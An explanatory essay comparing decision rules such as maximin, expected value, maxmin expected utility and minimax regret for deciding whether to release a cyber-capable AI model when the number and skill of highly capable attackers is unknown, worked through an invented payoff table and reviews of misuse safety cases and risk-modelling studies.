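# Minimax regret and other robust decision methods for releasing AI capabilities when the attackers are unknown

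## The release decision and the two standard rules

Minimax regret, info-gap robustness and robust decision making are methods for choosing among options when nobody can put a credible probability on the event that matters most. They sit between two older, simpler rules, which are to plan for the worst case or to weight every outcome by its probability and choose the option with the best average. Planners use robust decision making widely in climate and disaster work, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), its suitability for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) remains largely untested. No published release decision appears to be based on any of these methods.

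Suppose an AI developer has trained a model that can find exploitable flaws in software, and must decide whether to release it. Many people would put the model to good use, but a very few might use it to bring down a power grid, and the developer cannot tell how many such people there are, if any. The developer has to worry about highly capable attackers, meaning people or groups with enough skill, resources and intent to use the capability to cause catastrophic harm.

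The company has roughly three options. It can release the capability to everyone (open access), release it to screened users with safeguards (vetted access), or not release it (withholding). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a finer scale of access, from systems that only the company's own staff can use, through access over the internet, to weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone can download. Releasing weights differs in kind from the other steps because a developer can close an account or tighten a filter but cannot recall a file that strangers have copied. Anthropic recently used vetted access for its Mythos model, which it kept from public release over cybersecurity concerns and restricted to a programme called Project Glasswing.

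Withholding a model may not be a neutral choice, because it can also hold back defenders. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) considers a laboratory that can release a cyber-capable model to the public, give it to defenders early, or embargo it. A defender, who must find a flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, races an attacker, who needs only a working exploit. Under an embargo, both sides keep the previous generation of tools, and the attacker still has fewer steps to complete. The defender does better with early access. The paper's capability figures came from a panel of language models standing in for experts, so its numbers deserve little weight, but the mechanism is easier to believe. The paper reports that Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos model, while access to it was still restricted, to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. If Anthropic had shown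 the model to nobody, many of those vulnerabilities would presumably have stayed open for longer.

### Safety cases and the attackers they cover

AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from safety-critical industries as a way to justify releases. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists its parts: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and the scope within which all this holds. A misuse safety case argues that the risk from people deliberately misusing the system to cause harm is acceptable in a stated setting.

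A safety case against misuse is easier to make when the developer can argue that the model is unable to do the dangerous thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sketches an inability argument of this kind for cyberattacks. Such an argument hardly depends on who the attackers are. Once the model has the capability, the developer has to argue that safeguards keep attackers from using it, and that argument depends heavily on who they are.

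Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a case of this second kind. Their top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards on, does not cause large-scale harm above a threshold "in expectation". The developer hires a red team, people paid to break the safeguards, and records how long each of them needs to get harmful requests answered. A formula then converts those times into harm. The yearly risk under a given deployment is

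$$R = a \, D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f(t)* the distribution of the time that attackers will put in, and *p(t)* the chance that an attempt of length *t* succeeds. Safeguards waste the attacker's time, which lowers *p(t)* for any given *t*. The risk that the developer answers for is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant at all.

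The red team's results inform only *p(t)*. Experts have to estimate *a*, *D* and *f(t)* by judgement, and Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The calculation also leaves out highly capable attackers, because it covers only novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. For everyone else, the case relies on a separate claim, which experts must vouch for, that the assistant could add to the risk only by helping novices.

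Developers do not agree on how to describe that attacker either. Zhang went through the safety policies that twelve of them had published by April 2026 and extracted every description of who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "well-resourced" or "terrorists". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an attacker. RAND, an American research organisation, has a five-step scale that runs from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most cyber-capable institutions, but its analysts built it to think about the theft of model weights rather than the misuse of models.

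In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues adapt the RAND scale to people who use AI against third parties. For each route of attack, they multiply attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then scale the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. On their central figures, a trusted-access scheme would keep the added cyber harm below $1 billion a year only if it cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would allow. They say the inputs are their own illustrative guesses. When they tried the same calculation for biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set a defensible limit.

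### Risk and deep uncertainty

All of these calculations require someone to estimate the probabilities. Economists have argued for a century about what to do when nobody can. In 1921 Frank Knight separated risk, where the odds are measurable, from uncertainty, where they are not. Roulette is an example of risk, and John Maynard Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

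Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which one can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. He adds a useful middle category, bounded uncertainty, in which one knows only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. Ignorance is worse than either, because the list of outcomes is itself incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) places frontier AI in the category of ignorance, on the ground that nobody has yet imagined many of the harms it could do.

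Deep uncertainty is now the common name for situations where the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the model linking actions to outcomes. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) treats the term as a synonym for Knightian uncertainty and for "ambiguity", Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 term.

*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes an experiment also associated with Ellsberg. One urn holds half red balls and half blue, and a second holds both colours in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour they are told to back. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because someone who avoids that urn when betting on red must think it less than half red, and so should prefer it when betting on blue. Farber allows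 that this behaviour may be irrational in a laboratory, but he thinks it reasonable in practice. If two models of a situation have completely different implications, the people using them probably do not understand the situation, and the truth may be something that neither model contains.

Some economists deny that uncertainty in Knight's sense exists. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, since their choices reveal one. On this view, a developer that releases a model has already shown what it believes about attackers and may as well state it as a probability. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer subjective probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about strangers and motor vehicles, yet the dogs still face real uncertainty. A probability inferred from the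 developer's choice only describes the developer, so it cannot provide the evidence the developer needs to make that choice.

### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to show the difficulty precisely. Each number is benefit minus harm, in arbitrary units. The world has two possible states, one with a highly capable attacker and one without.

| Option | No capable attacker | One capable attacker |
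|---|---|---|
| Open access | 100 | 100 − 1,000 = −900 |
| Vetted access | 70 | 70 − 200 = −130 |
| Withholding | 0 | 0 − 50 = −50 |

If there is no attacker, open access provides the most benefit because everybody can use the tool. Vetting turns away some honest users, so its benefit is 70. If there is an attacker, open access causes a harm of 1,000, which vetting and safeguards reduce to 200. Withholding still causes a loss of 50, because the attacker gets some help elsewhere and the defenders lack the tool.

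Two columns are a drastic simplification, but they are enough to show how the rules behave. A fuller table would have a column for every possible attacker distribution, which specifies how many would-be attackers there are and how likely each level of skill and intent is among them.

Dominitz and Manski describe the first step in such problems as eliminating dominated options. An option is dominated if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. None of the three options here is dominated, because open access is best in the left column and worst in the right, withholding is the reverse, and vetted access is second in both. Choosing among them requires a further rule, and Dominitz and Manski stress that there is no uniquely best way to make that choice.

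### Maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule for planning around the worst case. Maximin is the instruction to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Write *C* for the set of options, *S* for the set of states and *w(c, s)* for the value of option *c* in state *s*. The rule is then

$$\max_{c \in C} \; \min_{s \in S} \; w(c,s)$$

and one works it from the inside out. The worst outcome of open access is −900, of vetted access −130 and of withholding −50. The largest of those is −50, so maximin picks withholding.

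The left column doesn't affect this choice. If open access were worth 100,000 in a world without attackers, but still −900 in a world with one because an attack would wipe out the gain, the three worst outcomes would not change and maximin would still pick withholding. It would also pick withholding if everyone agreed that the odds of an attacker were one in a billion, because the formula doesn't use probabilities.

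### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Let *p* be the probability that a capable attacker exists. Open access then has an expected value of 100(1 − *p*) − 900*p*, which simplifies to 100 − 1,000*p*. The same step gives 70 − 200*p* for vetted access and −50*p* for withholding. (Risk analysts often work with expected loss, which is the same calculation with the sign reversed.)

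These are three straight lines. Open access starts highest and falls fastest. The break-even probability for any two options is the value of *p* at which their expected values are equal. For open and vetted access,

$$100 - 1{,}000p = 70 - 200p \;\Rightarrow\; 30 = 800p \;\Rightarrow\; p = 3.75\%$$

and for vetted access and withholding,

$$70 - 200p = -50p \;\Rightarrow\; 70 = 150p \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx 46.7\%$$

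Open access is therefore best below 3.75%, vetted access from there to 46.7%, and withholding above that. (Open access and withholding also cross, at about 10.5%, but vetted access beats them both at that point, so the crossing decides nothing.)

| Probability of a capable attacker | Open access | Vetted access | Withholding | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 68 | −0.5 | Open access |
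| 2% | 80 | 66 | −1 | Open access |
| 5% | 50 | 60 | −2.5 | Vetted access |
| 20% | −100 | 30 | −10 | Vetted access |
| 50% | −400 | −30 | −25 | Withholding |

So the two standard rules agree only when the attacker is nearly as likely as not.

The break-even points are also only as accurate as the harm figures used to calculate them. If an attack under open access did 10,000 of harm instead of 1,000, the lower break-even point would drop from 3.75% to about 0.3%. If screening let attackers through and an attack under vetted access did 400 of harm, the upper one would fall from 46.7% to 20%. A developer can at least test the screening against the kinds of attacker a red team can imitate.

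A developer does not need to know *p* exactly, only which of the three ranges it falls in. This is why Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when the uncertainty is bounded. He imagines a regulation, on cybersecurity for instance, that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulation is worth adopting wherever the true benefit lies in that range, because every value exceeds the cost. In the release example, if *p* were firmly bounded between 5% and 30%, the developer would choose vetted access. A bound of 1% to 10% would rule out withholding but not the other two options. If *p* could take any value, no option could be ruled out, and Sunstein grants that break-even analysis cannot help then.

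The principle of insufficient reason treats unknown possibilities as equally likely. With two states it sets *p* at 50%, and withholding wins narrowly, −25 to −30. But the left column could be split into two states, one where nobody has the skill and one where somebody has it but doesn't want to use it. Three equally likely states put *p* at one third, and vetted access then wins, 3.3 to −16.7. The result changes only because the possibilities are labelled differently. Sunstein calls the principle "essentially arbitrary", and it is hard to defend in this case.

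### What the two rules miss

Sunstein thinks maximin is sensible when little is lost by following it, a condition that matters later to the arguments for withholding. But he objects that under Knightian uncertainty the rule can impose high costs, give up large benefits and create uncertain risks of its own.

He asks the reader to imagine a society facing many possible catastrophes, none with a known probability, and just as many hazards that are merely very bad, some of them 90% likely. The society can eliminate any of these dangers, but doing so is expensive. Maximin requires spending on the catastrophes first, and eliminating even one might leave no money for the near-certain hazards. The rule can also forfeit large benefits. He supposes a new technology that, compared with a ban, would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would require banning it. He expects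 that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would likewise mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

The objection about new risks is strongest for a release decision, because adding a risk can reverse the rule's recommendation. Suppose the example had a third column, in which a rival's model arms the attacker anyway and the defenders are unprepared, and that withholding scored −400 there and vetted access no worse than −130. Maximin would then pick vetted access. Whoever lists the states therefore strongly influences the result, and a developer that wants a particular answer can usually think of a scenario that produces it.

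Economists' more common complaint is that maximin suits only someone with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein thinks this is mistaken because risk aversion presupposes probabilities, and under pure Knightian uncertainty there are none. He concedes that the complaint has some force when the uncertainty is bounded, for example when the chance of disaster is known to lie between 0.02% and 0.05%. With *p* in that range, open access in the example has an expected value of at least 99.5, but the maximin choice is still to withhold.

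Farber worries about the opposite mistake. He criticises the 2003 guidance on cost-benefit analysis from the US Office of Management and Budget, which told federal agencies that could not assess likelihoods to present a range of scenarios, but gave little advice on how to build or use them. Catastrophes are rare or unprecedented, so agencies are least likely to have numbers for them. If analysts sideline them for the sake of rigour, they base the decision on smaller, better-understood effects. In the release example, an analyst who enters only the outcomes she can quantify writes down 100, 70 and 0 and recommends open access. She never states a probability of attack, but her analysis is the same as if she had set *p* to zero.

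*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly criticizes cost-benefit analysis for AI as a poor fit for safety-critical settings with high uncertainty and harms that are hard to quantify. This criticism is relevant to current practice because Meta's and Anthropic's safety frameworks both mention weighing risks against benefits.

Farber prefers α-maxmin to maximin, which he calls a "blunt tool" where precaution is expensive. α-maxmin takes a weighted average of an option's worst and best cases, with a weight of α on the worst. He values it because officials have to state the best and worst cases they find plausible and how pessimistic they mean to be, so outsiders can check all three.

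In the release example, though, the α-maxmin score is 100 − 1,000α for open access, 70 − 200α for vetted access and −50α for withholding. These are the expected-value lines with α in place of *p*, so the best option changes at the same two points, 3.75% and 46.7%. The rule replaces the unknown *p* with an α that someone chooses. That may well be more honest, but it gives a developer and its critics no way to settle the matter when they choose different values.

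Under maximin, the developer withholds the capability, however unlikely an attacker is. Under expected value, an analyst who puts the chance of an attacker at 2% would choose open access, while a colleague who puts it at 5% would choose vetted access. Nobody has the evidence to say which of them is right.

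## What can credibly be said about rare, highly capable attackers

To decide whether the chance of a capable attacker is 2% or 5%, an analyst would normally start by counting past cases, but there are almost none for catastrophic misuse of AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) draws the usual conclusion that early estimates must rely heavily on expert judgement.

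Cybercrime is far more common than catastrophic attacks, but even its records leave out what a developer most needs to know. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) looked for data on nine kinds of attack. Attackers publish very little, and most of that concerns their successes. Victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can only report the attacks they notice. Data on how many groups exist and how often each one tries are sparse, and sources disagree widely about the same statistic. The records also go out of date. For example, the Cl0p ransomware group used to both encrypt and steal its victims' data, but now it increasingly just steals it.

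A new AI capability makes highly capable attackers even harder to count because it changes who can attack. A group that once lacked a malware specialist may no longer need one, so a count of last year's capable groups would miss it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature and reports that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

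### What a quiet record can show

A record with no events in it still carries some information. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on that risk. The standard calculation is short. Suppose that a catastrophic attack has the same probability *q* every year and that the years are independent. The chance of *n* quiet years in a row is then (1 − *q*)ⁿ, and the 95% upper limit is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

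$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Thirty years without an attack put an upper limit of 9.5% on the annual probability of one, and sixty years lower that limit to 4.9%. If the true probability were higher than 9.5%, the chance of thirty years without an attack would be less than one in twenty.

These limits are too loose to help much. Suppose the figures in the release example cover one year of deployment, so that *p* is a yearly probability. Open access stops being the best option when *p* reaches 3.75%. Bringing the limit below that would take 79 years without such an attack, which is longer than computer networks have existed.

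The calculation also assumes a constant rate of attacks, and a new capability undermines that assumption. If AI tools have tripled the rate since the quiet years, the thirty-year limit rises from 9.5% to 28.5%. Nobody can tell from the old record whether the right factor is one, three or ten, so choosing it still requires expert judgement.

### The dispute over bioterrorism

The US government has tried using expert judgement on a large scale. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, meant to guide spending on biodefence. Its contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, used an event tree, a branching diagram that runs from the terrorists' decision to attack to the consequences. Dozens of experts supplied probabilities for each branch, such as the chance that terrorists would select a given pathogen and then acquire it. Other models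 estimated the casualties. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by risk.

DHS asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, to review the work. The council's report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), found mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated probability models and far more detail than the data could support. Its most basic criticism concerned the terrorists' choices. According to a draft that DHS (2008) quotes in its reply, the probability that an adversary chooses a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Unlike earthquakes, terrorists can study defences and pick whatever those defences miss.

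*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), by five members of the committee, illustrates this with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They imagine experts giving a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing planes as the weapon. Analysts would have multiplied the two probabilities by each other and by the number of deaths, found a tiny risk, and dismissed it.

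The argument as stated is weaker than it looks, because although any precisely described plot has a small probability, an analyst who adds up the risk over every plot may still get a large total. A better version is that a plot's probability depends partly on its consequences, since al-Qaeda chose its plot because it would be deadly and the defences were poor. Experts who estimate probability and consequences separately may therefore underrate the worst plots the most.

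DHS answered that its intelligence analysts had already considered the terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities. It noted that Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had defended this possibility at a February 2007 meeting. DHS also criticized the committee's proposal to model terrorists as choosing whatever attack best serves their goals. It argued that this becomes planning for the worst case, since it assumes that terrorists know which choices will do the most damage. The US government had spent a decade on such models and still could not always predict the consequences. To model terrorists' choices properly, an analyst would need to know what they *believe* an attack would achieve, and DHS said that no such data existed.

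DHS was defending its own product against a draft, but it had a point, because the committee would have replaced a doubtful probability with a doubtful assumption about the attacker's competence. DHS also asked two risk analysts, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Barry Ezell, to poll specialists and review the literature. It read their findings as showing that using experts' probabilities for terrorist decisions was reasonable at best and scientifically debatable at worst. DHS later promised to adopt every recommendation that was "credible, substantiated and actionable", which left it room to reject some.

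The assessment would have been of limited use to an AI developer even if DHS had been right about everything, because it expressed each agent's risk as a share of the total. DHS said its senior officials wanted relative risks, not absolute ones. Relative risks may be enough to divide up a vaccine budget, but they can't show whether *p* is above or below 3.75%, which a developer has to know when deciding on open access.

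Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, criticised a method that US agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Threat is the chance of an attack, vulnerability the chance that it succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does. Cox argued that methods built on this formula have limitations that can make them worse at directing resources to where they reduce risk most.

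An example with invented numbers shows one way this can happen. Plant A is unguarded half the time, and an attacker who watches the gate strikes whenever the guard is away. Its average threat and average vulnerability are both 0.5, so with damage of 100, the formula gives a risk of 25. The real expected damage is 50, because every attack comes when the plant is unguarded. At Plant B, threat and vulnerability are both a steady 0.6, so the formula gives 36, which is correct. An official using the formula would protect Plant B first, although Plant A has the higher expected damage.

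The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called risk as *a function of* threat, vulnerability and consequence a "philosophically suitable framework". A function doesn't have to be a product, so that verdict is consistent with the plant example. The National Academies also cited Cox when warning that pitfalls in risk analysis tools might sometimes invalidate the results. Breaking risk into parts therefore seems fine, as long as nobody multiplies the averages of correlated parts.

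### Numbers for AI misuse

The most detailed attempt to put numbers on AI misuse so far comes from SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, and its collaborators. Murray and colleagues modelled nine cyberattack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state groups. They calculate the yearly damage in each scenario as

$$\text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

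They split each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and calculate its chance of success by multiplying together the probabilities of completing each step given the one before.

The team first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using past incidents, industry data and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks, Cybench (hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (real software vulnerabilities). For one scenario, ransomware against small companies, nine human experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their differences in a workshop and then estimated again. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, which was too much work to repeat for all nine scenarios. For the other eight, the team prompted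 a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different imaginary specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline. An AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks raised it significantly further. For espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage with the 2025 systems was below the baseline. The team attributes this partly to the language model's estimates reflecting an assumption that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to those estimates having narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages.

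The human experts' disagreements are more informative than the totals. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for the chance of completing a step. The team notes that a probability cannot exceed 1, which may explain part of the difference. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently because they overlooked it. The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. The increases in total risk were also much larger with the humans' estimates than with the model's, in places by more than a factor of ten.

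The experts disagreed most about how many people will attempt an attack. This is unhelpful for a release decision because a developer cannot find this out by testing, though it can test whether its model helps someone complete a step of an attack.

The average is also sensitive to extreme values. In the human estimates for small-company ransomware, a few very large values pulled the average risk with AI above the 75th percentile. Expected loss is that average, so a developer minimising it would be relying mostly on the extreme values, which the experts presumably know least about.

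Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They describe the results as illustrative and hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint their disagreements. Two other features limit what a developer could learn from the work. The researchers assume that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous capabilities, so their models fit open access or failed safeguards better than vetted access. Also, only the language model estimated some of the scenarios, including those closest to an attack on a power grid, in which sophisticated groups sabotage infrastructure.

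Clymer and colleagues' safety case for safeguards has a similar weakness. Its formula multiplies the expected number of attempts by their chance of success, much as the infrastructure formula multiplies threat by vulnerability. It assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, spread evenly and independent of one another. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative.

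They also simulate the discovery of a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets the model to answer any harmful request. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the acceptable threshold. The developer has promised to respond within one month, so it has time to act. But they assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people attempt an attack. A working jailbreak on a public forum would probably attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Attempts and success would then rise together, as they do at Plant A, and the risk could cross the threshold in less than three months.

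*Dark Speculation* starts from a different worry, which is that analysts will leave out disasters nobody has thought of. It uses the name "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. The remedy it proposes is a routine in which one team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate team of insurance underwriters gives each a probability and a cost. The two teams repeat this, so that more and more scenarios move from unimagined to imagined, and decision-makers get summary figures. Its mathematical model adds up the losses from catastrophes that arrive at random:

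$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

where *N(t)* is the number of catastrophes up to time *t* and *Zᵢ* is the loss from each.

The precedent it offers is an exercise under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Insurers have to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta, given the street corner, the wind direction and the amount of explosive. This shows that underwriters can estimate the cost of an event that has never happened, but not that they can estimate its probability, because they are told to assume that the bomb goes off. In terms of the formula, the exercise covers *Z* but not *N*. Better scenarios would help a developer fill in the harm figures in its table and perhaps add missing columns, but someone would still have to guess the probability of a capable attacker.

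### Ranges instead of points

The economist Charles Manski would say that all these efforts face a trade-off between precise conclusions and believable ones. Dominitz and Manski restate his 2003 Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusions become. An analyst can always get a precise answer by assuming enough, but Manski calls the result "incredible certitude" when the assumptions are not believable.

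The alternative is partial identification, which means making only the assumptions one can defend and reporting the whole range of answers they allow. For example, 67.1% of households responded to the US Current Population Survey in July 2025. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of them said yes to some question. If nothing is known about the non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere from 40% (if none of them would say yes) to 73% (if all of them would). Assuming that non-respondents resemble respondents gives 60%, but there may be no good reason to assume that. A weaker assumption, that the share saying yes differs between the two groups by at most ten percentage points, gives a range of 57% to 63%.

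Dominitz and Manski stress that surveying more households would not narrow the range if the same proportion refused to answer. The same applies to attackers. Undetected groups are like non-respondents, and so are people who would attack only if they had a better tool. Investigators would learn little about either from a thousand more reports on the groups they caught.

The quiet record can be treated in the same way. If one assumes that AI has not changed the rate of catastrophic attacks, thirty quiet years put *p* between 0 and 9.5%. If one assumes only that AI has at most tripled it, the range is 0 to 28.5%. With no assumption about the change, *p* can be anything. (The first two ranges also rest on a 95% limit, so their upper ends are not absolute.)

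Each of these ranges replaces a single probability estimate with the set of all values that the evidence does not rule out. Maximin corresponds to the widest possible set, and expected value to a set with one member. Most of the evidence about attackers seems to justify a set between these two.

### Deciding by the worst probability in the set

A developer with a set of probabilities still needs a rule for choosing. The best-known one is maxmin expected utility, which the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler put on a formal footing in 1989. For each option, one finds the probability in the set that gives it the lowest expected value, and then one picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. If *P* is the set,

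$$\max_{c \in C} \; \min_{p \in P} \; \mathbb{E}_p[w(c,s)]$$

This looks like maximin with expected values in place of outcomes. The worst case is the highest probability of disaster that the evidence allows, which may be far below 1.

The rule explains the urn experiment that Farber describes, in which people avoid the urn with unknown proportions whichever colour they are told to back. Suppose someone thinks the share of red balls in that urn is between 30% and 70%. The chance of winning could then be as low as 30% for a bet on red, if 30% of the balls are red, or for a bet on blue, if 70% are. Under the rule, the urn known to be half red is therefore the better choice for both bets.

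In the release example, suppose *p* can lie anywhere between 0 and an upper bound *b*. Every option does worse as an attacker becomes more likely, so each option's expected value is lowest at *p* = *b*. The rule therefore scores each option by its expected value at *b*. It picks open access if *b* is below 3.75%, vetted access if *b* is between 3.75% and 46.7%, and withholding if *b* is higher.

The choice now depends on how much AI may have raised the rate of attacks since the quiet years. The table takes the thirty-year limit of 9.5% and applies the increase to all three options equally. (A release might also attract attackers by itself, which is a separate problem.)

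| Assumed increase in the rate | Upper end *b* | Option chosen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | Vetted access |
| At most threefold | 28.5% | Vetted access |
| At most fivefold | 47.5% | Withholding |
| No limit assumed | 100% | Withholding |

Vetted access is the best option as long as the rate has risen by less than a factor of about 4.9. Judging whether the rate has stayed below that threshold is much easier than estimating *p* exactly, and experts could plausibly agree on it even if they disagreed on other points. Open access is never the best option here, because the quiet record is too short to bring *b* below 3.75%.

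An obvious objection to the rule is that it uses only the upper end of the range. A developer who thinks that *p* lies between 0 and 10% gets the same recommendation as one who is sure that it lies between 9% and 10%, although the first has much more to lose by being cautious. An extreme value that the developer cannot rule out has as much influence as one it takes seriously, so whoever sets *b* has great power over the result. Minimax regret, applied to the same range, takes some account of the low end, where withholding gives up the most.

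### The case for stating a prior anyway

A Bayesian, who expresses every uncertainty as a probability and updates it as evidence arrives, would have the developer state a prior, its probability before seeing the evidence, instead of a range. The simplest version uses a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. If every yearly rate from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible at the start, then after *n* quiet years the probability of an attack in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Thirty quiet years give 1/32, or about 3.1%. That is below the 3.75% threshold, so the Bayesian chooses open access. With the same record and no increase in the rate, maxmin expected utility leads to vetted access.

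The Bayesian can deal with new capabilities too. Suppose she thinks that AI has either left the rate unchanged or tripled it, and gives tripling a probability of *w*. Her overall probability of an attack is then

$$3.125\% \times (1 - w) + 9.375\% \times w$$

This reaches 3.75% when *w* is exactly 10%. If she thinks tripling is less likely than that, she should choose open access. Otherwise, she should choose vetted access.

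Dominitz and Manski object to a Bayesian treatment of survey non-response because it requires a prior over the possible assumptions about the missing people, and there is commonly "little credible basis to choose a prior". The objection applies at least as strongly to choosing *w*, because nobody has data that would distinguish a *w* of 8% from one of 12%, yet the decision changes between them.

A Bayesian can fairly reply that the range was a judgement too. Someone decided that AI had raised the rate by at most a factor of three rather than five, and in the table a cap of five changes the choice to withholding. Analysts who refuse to state a prior still have to guess where the range ends, whereas a prior at least lets a developer treat a tenfold increase as possible but unlikely. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who claims that ranges are objective. It is less convincing against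 Manski, who asks only that analysts make assumptions they can defend, because "at most threefold" is a weaker claim than "threefold, with probability 10%" and ought to be easier to defend.

Another practical argument for numbers is that they can be checked against later events. Murray and colleagues note that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and real-world harm doesn't rise, reviewers can correct the model. This works for ransomware, where there are many attacks every year, but hardly works for catastrophes. Take the two colleagues who put the yearly chance of an attacker at 2% and 5%, and suppose that every such attacker would cause a visible disaster. A year without a disaster has a probability of 98% on the first estimate and 95% on the second, so it is only weak evidence for the lower one. It would take about 96 such years in a row to favour the lower estimate by 20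 to 1, and the attackers and their tools would have to stay the same throughout.

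## Minimax regret

In the release example, maximin favours withholding without accounting for the benefits lost. According to Dominitz and Manski, Leonard Savage criticised the pessimism of considering only worst cases in his 1951 review of Abraham Wald's work. He suggested another rule, which economists now call minimax regret. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) also credits the economist Jürg Niehans with the idea.

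Regret here is a number, not a feeling. The regret of an option in a given state is how much worse it does there than the best available option in that state. Minimax regret is the instruction to choose the option whose largest regret over all states is smallest. In the same notation as maximin, the rule is

$$\min_{c \in C} \; \max_{s \in S} \; \Big[ \max_{d \in C} w(d,s) - w(c,s) \Big]$$

In the release example, the regret for each entry in the table is the best entry in its column minus that entry. The best entry is 100, from open access, when there is no attacker, and −50, from withholding, when there is one.

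| Option | Regret, no attacker | Regret, one attacker | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 0 | 850 | 850 |
| Vetted access | 30 | 80 | 80 |
| Withholding | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Vetted access has the smallest of the three maxima, so the rule picks it.

Unlike maximin, minimax regret takes account of the left column. If open access were worth 100,000 in a world without attackers, minimax regret would select it instead, because its largest regret would still be 850, while the regret of each of the other two options would be nearly 100,000.

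Losses that the developer cannot affect also make no difference to minimax regret. Suppose that an unrelated disaster lowers every payoff by 1,000 whenever there is no attacker. The left column becomes −900, −930 and −1,000. The worst outcome of open access is still −900, but those of vetted access and withholding are now −930 and −1,000, so maximin switches to open access. The regrets stay the same because the disaster lowers every entry in the column equally. Splitting the left column in two, which changed the answer under the principle of insufficient reason, doesn't change the answer under minimax regret because it only repeats a column of regrets.

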